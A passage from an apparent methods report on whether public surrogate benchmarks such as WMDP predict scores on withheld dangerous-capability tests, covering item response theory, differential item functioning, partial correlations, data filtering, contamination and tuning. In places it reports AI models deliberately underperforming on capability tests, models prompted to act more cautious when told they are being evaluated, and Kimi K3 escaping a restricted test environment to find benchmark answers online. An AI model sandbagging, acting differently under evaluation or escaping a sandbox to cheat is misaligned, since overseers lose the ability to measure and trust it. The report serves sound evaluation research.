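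A harmless twin keeps the language of the hazardous question but changes the subject, so its difficulty could match the original's more or less closely than a translation's does. Still, experts can't assume that a twin that looks equivalent will be equally hard for models. A low item-level correlation wouldn't show that the surrogate is useless for forecasting, because the quirks of individual questions partly cancel out over hundreds of items. Total scores can therefore agree well even when results on individual pairs don't.

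### Questions that are harder for some models

If a withheld item is hard for every model, its difficulty, b, already accounts for that. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that two groups of models with the same ability have different chances of getting an item right. Suppose some developers removed papers on dangerous pathogens from their training data and others did not. If the two groups did equally well on surrogate items but the filtered models failed a withheld item more often, that item would depend on something the surrogates don't measure.

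The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for this by sorting models into bands of similar ability and comparing the groups within each band. The table shows invented results for one withheld item.

| Ability on surrogate items | Unfiltered models right | Filtered models right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 |
| Low | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 |

In the high band, the odds of a right answer are 8 to 2 for unfiltered models and 4 to 6 for filtered ones, so the odds ratio is 6. The method combines the bands into a single ratio, which here is also 6. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. A single item with a high ratio might just be oddly worded. If many withheld items had ratios well above 1 and their harmless twins did not, that would be good evidence of a hazard-specific departure.

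The result depends heavily on how the analyst matches the models. Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items. When they matched models on a single overall score for refusing harmful requests, 13 items showed DIF. When they matched separately within three kinds of item (direct requests, requests set in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material), only one item still showed DIF. Most of the original 13 may have stood out because the overall score combined behaviours that don't vary together.

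Stewart and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Ability scores for one kind of item use the same items that the analyst is testing, so they can hide a real difference between developers. Similarly, if withheld items counted towards the ability score used for matching, the filtered models would look less able overall and part of the gap would disappear. An analyst looking for a hazard-specific skill should therefore match models on surrogate items alone, preferably from the same field.

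Two groups of models can differ in overall performance without any item showing differential item functioning (DIF). Models available only through their developers passed 78% of HarmBench items on average, compared with 51% for models with downloadable weights, but no item showed DIF between the two groups.

Dhar and colleagues used another method. As anchors, they chose the quarter of problems whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, and used them to align each language's scale with the English one. They then tested whether each remaining problem had become harder or easier by more than its margin of error. They found the instability in particular problems rather than in a whole language. A developer could compare withheld items with their twins in the same way, but would need to choose the anchors carefully. If every withheld item were harder because of its dangerous content,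 the anchors would be harder too, and aligning the scales would remove the difference the developer was looking for.

### What IRT has shown about dangerous-capability tests

The closest study comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to biology benchmarks to find out what newer models can do that older ones could not. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder ones still separates models. Recent gains came mostly in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

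This pattern would make a surrogate's total score less sensitive to important changes. Suppose every strong model passes the same 80% of the items, and a new model raises the success rate on the remaining, difficult items from 30% to 60%. The total score rises only from 86% to 92%. A developer choosing surrogate items to pair with withheld ones should therefore start with the difficult items. Gains on those items may not accompany gains on the withheld ones, and RAND's summary of the study mentions no comparison between the two.

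WMDP's public biology questions also differ widely in how well they distinguish between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula to 29 models' answers to all 1,273 questions. Discrimination varied more from item to item than in any of the five other safety benchmarks they studied, so a few questions account for most of the separation between models. The formula does not account for guessing, and 29 models are few for estimating so many items, so the ranking of individual questions is uncertain. Even so, twins chosen at random from WMDP would probably include many that barely distinguish one model from another.

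Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a much larger panel of 192 models and 5,255 items from eight public safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of underlying factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, but all rejected a single factor. The benchmarks are public and mostly test how models behave when asked for something harmful, so the study provides no pairs of released and withheld hazardous items.

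If a model can refuse, a harmless twin that looks dangerous may measure the model's caution instead of its knowledge. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other, but both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Ai2, a US research institute, found a related split within one benchmark, WildJailbreak, where harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and harmless ones with general reasoning. Testers would need to record refusals separately from wrong answers on both halves of each pair.

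### Answers that don't fit a model's ability

IRT can also show that one model's pattern of answers is suspicious. A person-fit check adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of a model's results and compares the sum with the one expected for a model of that ability. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right, a right answer contributes −0.1 and a wrong one −2.3. A model that fails many easy items and passes hard ones has an unusually low sum, even if its total score looks normal.

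Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the check on HarmBench by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that the check wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of about 30 runs when the extra caution applied only to one category of harm, and 97% when the caution applied only to prompts containing a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% when the caution applied to every item, because a model that changes its behaviour equally on all items looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's new ability with its earlier record caught 84% of these runs.

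The prompt in this experiment told the models to pretend to be safer, not less knowledgeable. A model trained to hide what it knows might be harder to detect, but the same logic would apply to a knowledge test. A model that answered surrogate items normally and deliberately failed withheld ones would have an unusual pattern across the combined set. Person-fit can't distinguish deliberate failure from ignorance, though, because a model whose developer filtered dangerous papers out of its training data would have much the same pattern. A model that held back equally on both sets of items would look weak, and its two scores would agree.

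### What could developers publish?

Item-level results can leak some of what the owners of a withheld test want to protect. A table of which models pass which dangerous steps would show an attacker which model to ask. A list of the steps in order of difficulty would show where an attacker most needs help. Twins are a particular problem because the closeness that makes them better for measurement may also make them riskier to publish. Someone who read the question about a harmless strain could guess the withheld question by substituting a dangerous strain.

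Removing the labels helps, but perhaps not enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified 13 of 14 models from their patterns of answers alone. Someone who suspected that a certain question was on a secret test could similarly put it to the same models and look for an item with a matching pattern of right and wrong answers. Repeated releases can also reveal results on single items. If a developer reports the number of right answers on 33 items and later on 34, the difference shows how each model did on the new one.

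Summaries over many items carry less risk and would still answer most of an outsider's questions.

| Summary | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each model's four counts, added up over all pairs | Raw agreement and kappa |
| Agreement after shuffling twins within a subject | Whether the matching adds anything |
| A histogram of withheld items' difficulties on the surrogate scale | Whether the withheld test is harder, and by how much |
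| A curve from surrogate ability to expected withheld score | What withheld score to expect from a new model |
| The number of items with DIF, without saying which | How common hazard-specific departures might be |

Patel and colleagues already publish some of this for GIM. They released the difficulty and discrimination of each public problem, but only a histogram of difficulties for the private ones. They also plot each leaderboard entry's public ability against its private ability. A developer with a withheld biology test could release the same kinds of chart if the test has enough items that no histogram bar represents just one or two recognisable questions.

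The curve would be the most useful of these summaries, but outsiders would need to know how well it predicts models that weren't used to fit it. Patel and colleagues ran a related check on their scale by removing each leaderboard entry in turn, refitting all the problems and scoring the removed entry again. No entry's estimated ability moved by more than 0.063 units. However, many entries are the same model at different settings, so a closely related entry usually stayed in the fit. For a withheld test, the developer should leave out all the models from one company at a time and publish how far the predicted scores were from the real ones.

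## Does the agreement show a hazard-specific skill or only general capability?

Stronger AI models do better on nearly every test, so surrogate and withheld scores would probably correlate highly even if the surrogate measured nothing dangerous. On WMDP, most of the difference in scores between ordinary models tracks their general capability. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether WMDP and withheld test scores also depend on a shared, more specific skill.

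### How well do unrelated tests agree?

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of public benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Sharing a category therefore added only about 0.1 to the median correlation. A correlation of 0.75 between a biology surrogate and a withheld biology test would be ordinary for any two benchmarks.

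These figures rise when the panel includes a wide range of models. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

### WMDP and the capability score of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely WMDP follows general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of commonsense, maths, medicine, academic knowledge and similar subjects, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models:

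capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, each w is that benchmark's weight, and the squared weights add up to 1. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3% among 27 base models, which had no chat training.

The first component's 70.8% share of the variance mostly restates how well the benchmarks agree, so it doesn't explain why their scores rise together. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. The chat models' benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, for which the formula gives 70% with 12 tests.

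Ren and colleagues then correlated accuracy on WMDP with the capability score and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They could estimate training compute for 21 of the 26 models.

| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with capability score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

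Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a model that knows more about weapons gets a lower score. The paper therefore prints all six correlations as negative numbers, such as −87.5% for biology and capability. The table reverses the signs.

In this panel, WMDP biology tracked general capability about as closely as general benchmarks did. The 12 tests in the capability score correlate with that score at about 0.84 on average (the square root of 0.708), while WMDP biology, which wasn't one of them, correlated with it at 0.875. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated at only 0.777. Someone who knew only each model's size and how much text it was trained on could have ranked these models on WMDP biology with a correlation of about 0.91.

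Ren and colleagues asked whether developers could pass off ordinary capability gains as safety gains. They concluded that WMDP was not prone to this, because more capable models get worse safety scores on it. For a surrogate, however, the same correlation is a problem, because agreement with a withheld test could come from general capability alone. Ren and colleagues use the term "jangle fallacy" for assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

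The panel ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, so the correlations could be much lower among today's leading models. Even in this panel, a correlation of 0.875 leaves about 23% of the variation in WMDP biology ranks unexplained. That remainder includes some noise, along with any domain skill or hazard-specific skill.

### Is there more than one dimension?

Later analyses of newer models also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied tests, including video, games and computer use, and its first component explained only about half of the variance. Every benchmark that contributed much to that component had a positive weight.

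Epoch AI also found a weaker second component of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but poor at vision and very hard maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce. The analysis could easily have missed a biology component, because none of the benchmarks with the largest weights was a dedicated biology test.

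Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

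The distinction matters for surrogates because a model that is good at everything else will also be good at the withheld questions in a deep world, but might not be in a contingent world if its developer did no work on that subject. Epoch AI suggests testing which world we are in with an uncontaminated benchmark on an unusual subject. A withheld test of hazardous biology would be a good candidate, because its questions are private and developers have little commercial reason to train for them.

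The first component partly reflects model size and release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor on a 2026 leaderboard. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop included zero, so its size is very uncertain.

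Zhu's study also shows that a group of tests can carry extra information without forming a factor of its own. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. However, when Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, a single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, and it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. Still, a factor analysis that found no separate biology factor would not prove that biology tests add nothing.

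A more direct approach would compare a biology index with a general one. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several biosecurity benchmarks using the same method as Epoch AI's general index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. SecureBio didn't give a correlation between the two when it announced its index, but anyone could calculate one because both are public. Informal evidence suggests it would be high. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai (2025) said that trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio".

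Two indices that both rise over time will correlate whatever they measure, so the comparison should use models released at about the same time. It should also account for refusals. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower on biology than older ones in the same family because safeguards make them refuse.

### Taking general capability out of the correlation

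If two tests share nothing except general capability, and correlate with it at 0.88 and 0.92, they should correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.81. Suppose the surrogate and withheld scores actually correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation shows how large the extra 0.09 is compared with the variation that general capability leaves unexplained:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

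Here x is the surrogate score, y is the withheld score and g is the general capability score. With these invented figures,

partial r = (0.90 − 0.8096) / √(0.2256 × 0.1536) = 0.0904 / 0.1861 = 0.49

An analyst would get the same answer by predicting both scores from general capability and correlating the prediction errors. A value of 0.49 means that models that score higher than predicted on the surrogate also tend to score higher than predicted on the withheld test.

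The partial correlation is very sensitive to the correlations used to calculate it. If the correlations with general capability were 0.94 and 0.95 instead, their product would be 0.893 and the partial correlation would be only 0.07, even with the surrogate and withheld scores still correlating at 0.90. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.95, so 20 models are too few to reliably distinguish 0.88 from 0.94.

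The interval for the partial correlation is also wide. Fisher's method uses √(n − 4) here instead of √(n − 3) because of the extra variable. With 20 models, it gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.77 for a partial correlation of 0.49, which ranges from almost no specific link to a strong one. For a partial correlation of 0.07, it gives −0.40 to 0.50.

A high correlation between two scores sometimes shrinks sharply when a third score is held constant. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between two scores of models' reasoning, but a partial correlation of only 0.15 after controlling for a third.

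However, a low partial correlation doesn't prove that general capability explains all of the agreement. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues adjusted for a composite of MMLU and GPQA and found no significant link between three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. With about 19 models, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true size was at least 0.62, so they don't treat the result as evidence that no link exists. To have the same chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.49, they would need about 32 models.

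### A noisy capability score leaves some capability behind

A partial correlation can also be too high if the control variable is measured imprecisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49, and adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings captured only part of the effect of heat.

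A general capability score is noisy like those ratings, although it is usually much more reliable. In the invented example, fairly little noise would be enough to produce the entire partial correlation of 0.49. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.90, correcting its correlations with the two tests for noise gives 0.93 and 0.97. Their product is 0.90, which equals the correlation between the surrogate and withheld scores, so the corrected partial correlation is zero. With a reliability of 0.95, the corrected partial correlation would be 0.34.

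Testing more models doesn't solve this. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings become more common as samples grow, because the leftover effect of the badly measured variable becomes easier to detect. A developer should therefore estimate the reliability of the capability score and report the partial correlation with and without correcting for measurement error.

The result also depends on the benchmarks used to adjust for general capability. Wang and colleagues warn that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, not tool use or planning. If a surrogate and a withheld test both required planning, adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores would not remove the agreement due to general planning ability, which could then be mistaken for a hazard-specific skill.

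The opposite error is to adjust for a capability score that includes biology, which removes some of the domain skill along with general capability. Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks included MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. GPQA, which has biology questions, has the largest weight in Epoch AI's first component. For a biology surrogate, an analyst should rebuild the capability score without its biology and medical questions.

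Noise in the withheld test lowers the partial correlation. The 122-question test in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.92 in a wide panel, so about 8% of the variation in its scores was noise. If general capability explained 85% of the variation, about half of the remaining 15% would be noise. Even a surrogate that measured exactly the same hazard-specific skill would then have a partial correlation of only about 0.7.

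### Tests that should predict worse

With a control benchmark, a developer doesn't have to define general capability. The developer picks a test on an unrelated subject, such as law or maths, and checks whether it predicts the withheld scores as well as the surrogate does. If a law exam predicts performance on a withheld virology test as well as public virology questions do, there is no sign that the surrogate's virology content improves the prediction.

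The control should match the surrogate in format, length and difficulty, because a noisier or easier test would predict worse for those reasons alone. WMDP's cybersecurity questions are a good candidate control for its biology questions. Both sets use a four-choice format, and they correlated almost equally with Ren and colleagues' capability score, at 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.875 for biology. If the biology questions predicted a withheld biology test much better than the cybersecurity questions did, general capability would be a poor explanation of the agreement.

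The difference between the two correlations needs its own significance test, because both come from the same models. Suppose the surrogate correlates with the withheld test at 0.90, the control correlates with it at 0.80, and the surrogate and the control correlate with each other at 0.85. Under Williams's test, a standard method for comparing two correlations that share a variable, the difference would not be significant with 20 models but would be with about 28.

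Desai and colleagues used a similar comparison to check whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. BBQ is a test of social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The correlations differed by 0.15 on average (interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Similarly, if a virology question mostly requires careful reading, a wrong answer might not show that the model lacks virology knowledge.

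An unrelated control can show that a surrogate measures more than general capability, but the additional factor could be ordinary knowledge of biology. To find a hazard-specific skill, the developer also needs a harmless test from the same field. The surrogate should still predict the withheld scores after the developer adjusts for general capability and scores on the harmless test.

SecureBio's three tests allow a rough version of the last step, with molecular biology as the harmless test, virology standing in for the surrogate and pathogens standing in for the withheld test. Across the six models in Meta's June 2026 table, virology and pathogen scores have a rank correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for molecular biology lowers it to 0.27, with an interval of roughly −0.81 to 0.93. Six models are too few to show whether the agreement reflects a hazard-specific skill, but a developer with access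 to these tests could repeat the calculation on more models.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The logic of these comparisons comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test needs both convergent and discriminant validity. It has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of different traits. Too high a correlation with a measure of a different trait therefore counts against the test.

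Their classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness. These results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske also observed that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The table shows invented results for virology and maths, each tested with multiple-choice questions and with written answers.

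| | Public virology, multiple choice | Withheld virology, written | Maths, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld virology, written | 0.80 | | |
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.69 | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The public and withheld virology tests correlate at 0.80, which is good convergent evidence. Virology and maths tests in different formats correlate less strongly, at 0.70 and 0.69, so the subject makes some difference. But each virology test correlates more strongly with the maths test in its own format, at 0.85 and 0.84, than with the other virology test. Format therefore matters more than subject here, and the surrogate fails one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements. Their remaining requirement is that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used, which takes at least three traits to check.

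A single published correlation of 0.80 would have shown none of this. Real benchmarks often have the same weakness. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings correlated about as well between a knowledge test and a reasoning test as between two tests of the same kind. A single underlying ability fitted to both kinds of test predicted models' answers to individual questions about as well as separate abilities did.

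### Changing one skill at a time

These methods all compare models as developers built them, and developers usually improve many skills together. In their unlearning test, Li and colleagues instead changed one skill by removing a model's knowledge of a whole field.

A developer could also add knowledge by training a model further on harmless virology papers, then run the surrogate, the withheld test and controls such as maths and chemistry. If the surrogate score rose by 10 points and the withheld score by 8 while the control scores stayed the same, general capability couldn't explain the gains. The two virology tests would have to share at least a domain skill. If only the surrogate score rose, the surrogate would depend on textbook knowledge that the withheld questions don't need.

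The reverse experiment would be to improve a model's general reasoning, for example by training it on maths problems, without teaching it any biology. If its score on the withheld questions rose about as much as its maths score, that would mean the withheld questions are hard mainly because of the reasoning they require. A general capability index might then predict scores on them better than a surrogate made of factual questions.

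Neither experiment isolates a hazard-specific skill. To do that, a developer would have to change only the model's knowledge of the dangerous part of the field, and repeat the experiment on several base models. Removing that knowledge is safer than adding it, which would deliberately make a model more dangerous.

### Is a surrogate for general capability still useful?

A surrogate that agrees with private tests only because both track general capability can still predict the private results well, as long as developers keep training models in similar ways. Outsiders can also run it on models too new or obscure to appear in an index of general capability.

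Such a surrogate can also be defended by arguing that general capability is itself the source of the danger. Ren and colleagues take the correlations with WMDP to mean that the potential for misuse grows as models become more capable overall. If dangerous ability is general reasoning applied to published biology, adjusting for general capability removes what the tests should detect. A partial correlation near zero would then mean that there is no separate hazard-specific skill to measure, not that the surrogate had failed.

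However, such a surrogate adds little to a general capability index. In the first invented example, general capability alone explains 85% of the variation in withheld scores, and adding the surrogate raises this to 88%. In the second, general capability alone explains 90%, and adding the surrogate doesn't change this.

The surrogate could add the most information about models that score unusually high or low on it for their general capability, and the two explanations predict different results for these models. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on the surrogate than its general index predicts, and scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the partial correlation is 0.49, the model's score on the withheld test should be about 4 points higher than the index predicts. If the correlation is 0.07, the expected difference is less than 1 point, and a developer would do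 better to use the index alone.

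## What makes public and withheld scores come apart?

A surrogate score predicts a withheld score only for models that resemble the ones already run on both tests. The prediction can fail when developers change what a model learns or which questions it will answer, and it also fails once models score too high on the surrogate. Some of these causes make a model look safer on the public test than on the private one, and others make it look more dangerous, so no single correction works for all of them.

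### Removing hazardous material from training data

Some developers try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing documents about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by building several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, they had another AI model extract 6,178 specialist terms from scientific papers related to biological threats, and dropped any document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

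| Test | Unfiltered model (%) | Strictly filtered model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 |
| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 |
| Average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU | 56.05 | 55.53 |

The multiple-choice score fell by 7.6 points, more than three times its sampling error, while the general average fell by half a point. Small differences between training runs are weak evidence, though, since a model with a milder filter in the last stage of training scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions (33.99%) than the strictly filtered one.

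Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a similar comparison with a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company found that the model's hacking ability rose with this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot then removed security-related data at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

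Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only modestly lowered its score on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training would therefore have added about 57 points, and removing the security data cancelled only about a sixth of that gain. Much of the rest probably came from general coding skill, which a filter for security data leaves in place.

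### Would a filter lower the withheld score more?

Neither comparison is enough to answer this question. O'Brien and colleagues did not test on any withheld items. The published figures for Moonshot's two versions come from a private test, with no matching score on a public surrogate such as WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The answer probably depends on how much the filter removes.

A narrow filter might remove only the most dangerous documents, WMDP's red level, and keep those at the yellow level. The withheld score would then fall while the surrogate score would barely change, so an outsider would overestimate how dangerous the model is.

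The filter in *Deep Ignorance* could have the opposite effect. O'Brien and colleagues took its terms from a collection that includes the papers behind WMDP's biology questions, so the filter may lower the WMDP score more than the withheld one, which would make the model look safer than it is. But the filter was also very broad. It caught 98% of the threat-related papers in a test set, and its terms included routine ones such as "bioinformatics", so it probably also removed a good deal of the material a withheld biology test would cover.

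Filtering should lower scores more on withheld questions that depend on rare facts than on those that a strong model can work out from ordinary science.

A developer could settle the question for its own model by running the public and withheld tests on a filtered and an unfiltered version. Outsiders usually have only the released version. They can look for an unusual profile, such as strong scores in most of biology and weak ones in virology, but they can't tell from this how narrow the filter was. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering their data and that none says precisely what or how much it removed.

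### Refusing only the hazardous questions

A model may answer a harmless surrogate item but refuse the hazardous item it stands for. If the tester counts refusals as wrong, two models with the same knowledge and surrogate score can get very different withheld scores.

A knowledge test poorly predicts the size of this error. *FUSE* compared knowledge with resistance to misuse in 12 commercial models. To measure resistance, a simulated attacker pressed each model over five rounds in 298 chemical and biological scenarios, and another AI model graded the responses. More knowledgeable models tended to resist better (the Spearman correlation was 0.557), but knowledge accounted for only about 31% of the variation in resistance ranks. Two models with almost identical knowledge differed by 29.7 points out of 100 in resistance.

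The true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to strong, since its 95% interval runs from 0.022 to 0.875. A separate significance test gave p = 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The models' knowledge was much more consistent across levels of hazard. When the researchers scored the models on only the 304 hazard-specific questions, the ranking correlated at 0.93 with the ranking on the full bank, and accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average. This is encouraging for surrogates, but all the questions are public, most of the 304 are about chemistry, and the panel runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, a wide range that makes a high correlation more likely.

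Three of the 12 models returned blank replies in 68% to 79% of the attacker's turns, which suggests a filter in the company's service rather than the model's own behaviour. *FUSE* counts a blank reply as a wrong answer in its knowledge test and as near-perfect resistance in its misuse test. A filter that blocked requests in both tests would therefore lower a model's knowledge score and raise its resistance score, distorting the correlation between them.

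A tester could spot the problem by checking whether a model refuses or leaves blank a much larger share of the withheld items than of the surrogate items. SecureBio's figures suggest this can happen with some models.

Researchers have also shown that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capability. If a model did this only on withheld items, its withheld score would be lower than its surrogate score predicts. A person-fit check might flag this pattern.

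### Training on the public questions

Anyone can download a released surrogate, so its questions can end up in a model's training data. This contamination raises the model's public score but not its withheld score. Several families of models scored higher on the public GSM8K than on the withheld GSM1k, which suggests that their training data was contaminated.

A model can gain an advantage on a public benchmark without seeing its questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave models further training on either the papers WMDP was based on or an equal length of general training text that their classifier had rated as closely related to biological threats. The papers raised WMDP scores noticeably more, especially when the models were given no answer options. One reason may be that scientific papers contain more relevant knowledge per page, which could also help on a withheld test. But some of the gain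 may come from facts that matter only because WMDP's writers chose to ask about them.

An AI agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a restricted test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Maier points out that Moonshot, on a public test of financial analysis, gave competing models a zero for any run in which they had looked up the reference answers. Withheld items are much safer from this because their answers aren't online.

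Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in independent tests of hacking, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Such a gap should make an evaluator suspicious. The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes. In a simulated attack on a computer network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reported.

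A shortage of hacking data can't fully explain the gap, because K3 also lagged in mathematics. Developers may have focused more on the popular benchmarks than on other skills. The Decoder suggested that the cause might be distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A model trained this way could learn the skills its teacher often displays and miss those the teacher tends to refuse to display.

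A new set of questions, like GSM1k, can reveal contamination, but it is useful for only a few rounds of testing if the evaluator publishes it. Evaluators can also check for contamination by giving a model the first half of a public question and seeing whether it can complete the rest word for word.

### Tuning a model until it fails

Developers who want a safer model have the opposite incentive, to score low on the surrogate. If they try many methods and settings and keep the version that scores lowest on WMDP, they select partly for lost knowledge and partly for quirks that affect only WMDP. The withheld score should then fall less than the WMDP score.

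A simple model shows why a surrogate can work well for ordinary models and badly for tuned ones. Suppose a surrogate score is the sum of an ability A, which the withheld test shares, and an unrelated part U, which affects only the surrogate. Then, on average,

withheld difference = surrogate difference × SD(A)² / (SD(A)² + SD(U)²)

Across ordinary models from many companies, A might have a standard deviation of 12 points and U one of 5. A model 10 points below average on the surrogate would be about 8.5 points below average on the withheld test. Among versions of one model that differ only in how the developer tuned them, A might have a standard deviation of 3 points and U one of 4. A version 10 points below the others on the surrogate would be only 3.6 points below on the withheld test. The questions are the same in both cases, but in the second the surrogate has become a target for tuning,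 and much of the variation in surrogate scores is unrelated to the hazard.

WMDP's designers intended it as a target for unlearning research, so this problem follows from its intended use. The problem also affects *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues chose a mix of training text partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score, trained until that score reached 50% on the full public set, and built the filter from WMDP's papers. These choices were sensible for a study of filtering, but they make the fall in WMDP scores weak evidence that scores on other questions would also fall.

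Their results also show that further training can undo a low score. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on an unwanted subject. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice WMDP score further than filtering did. But when the researchers trained the models a little more on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only the scores from before this extra training would have preferred circuit breaking, even though it was easier to undo.

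Anyone who can retrain a model can run a similar test. If the model's surrogate score jumps after a short period of harmless training, the earlier score reflected suppressed knowledge, not ignorance. An evaluator who can't retrain the model can use a second surrogate that the developer didn't use during tuning. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to the first surrogate.

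### When every strong model scores about 90%

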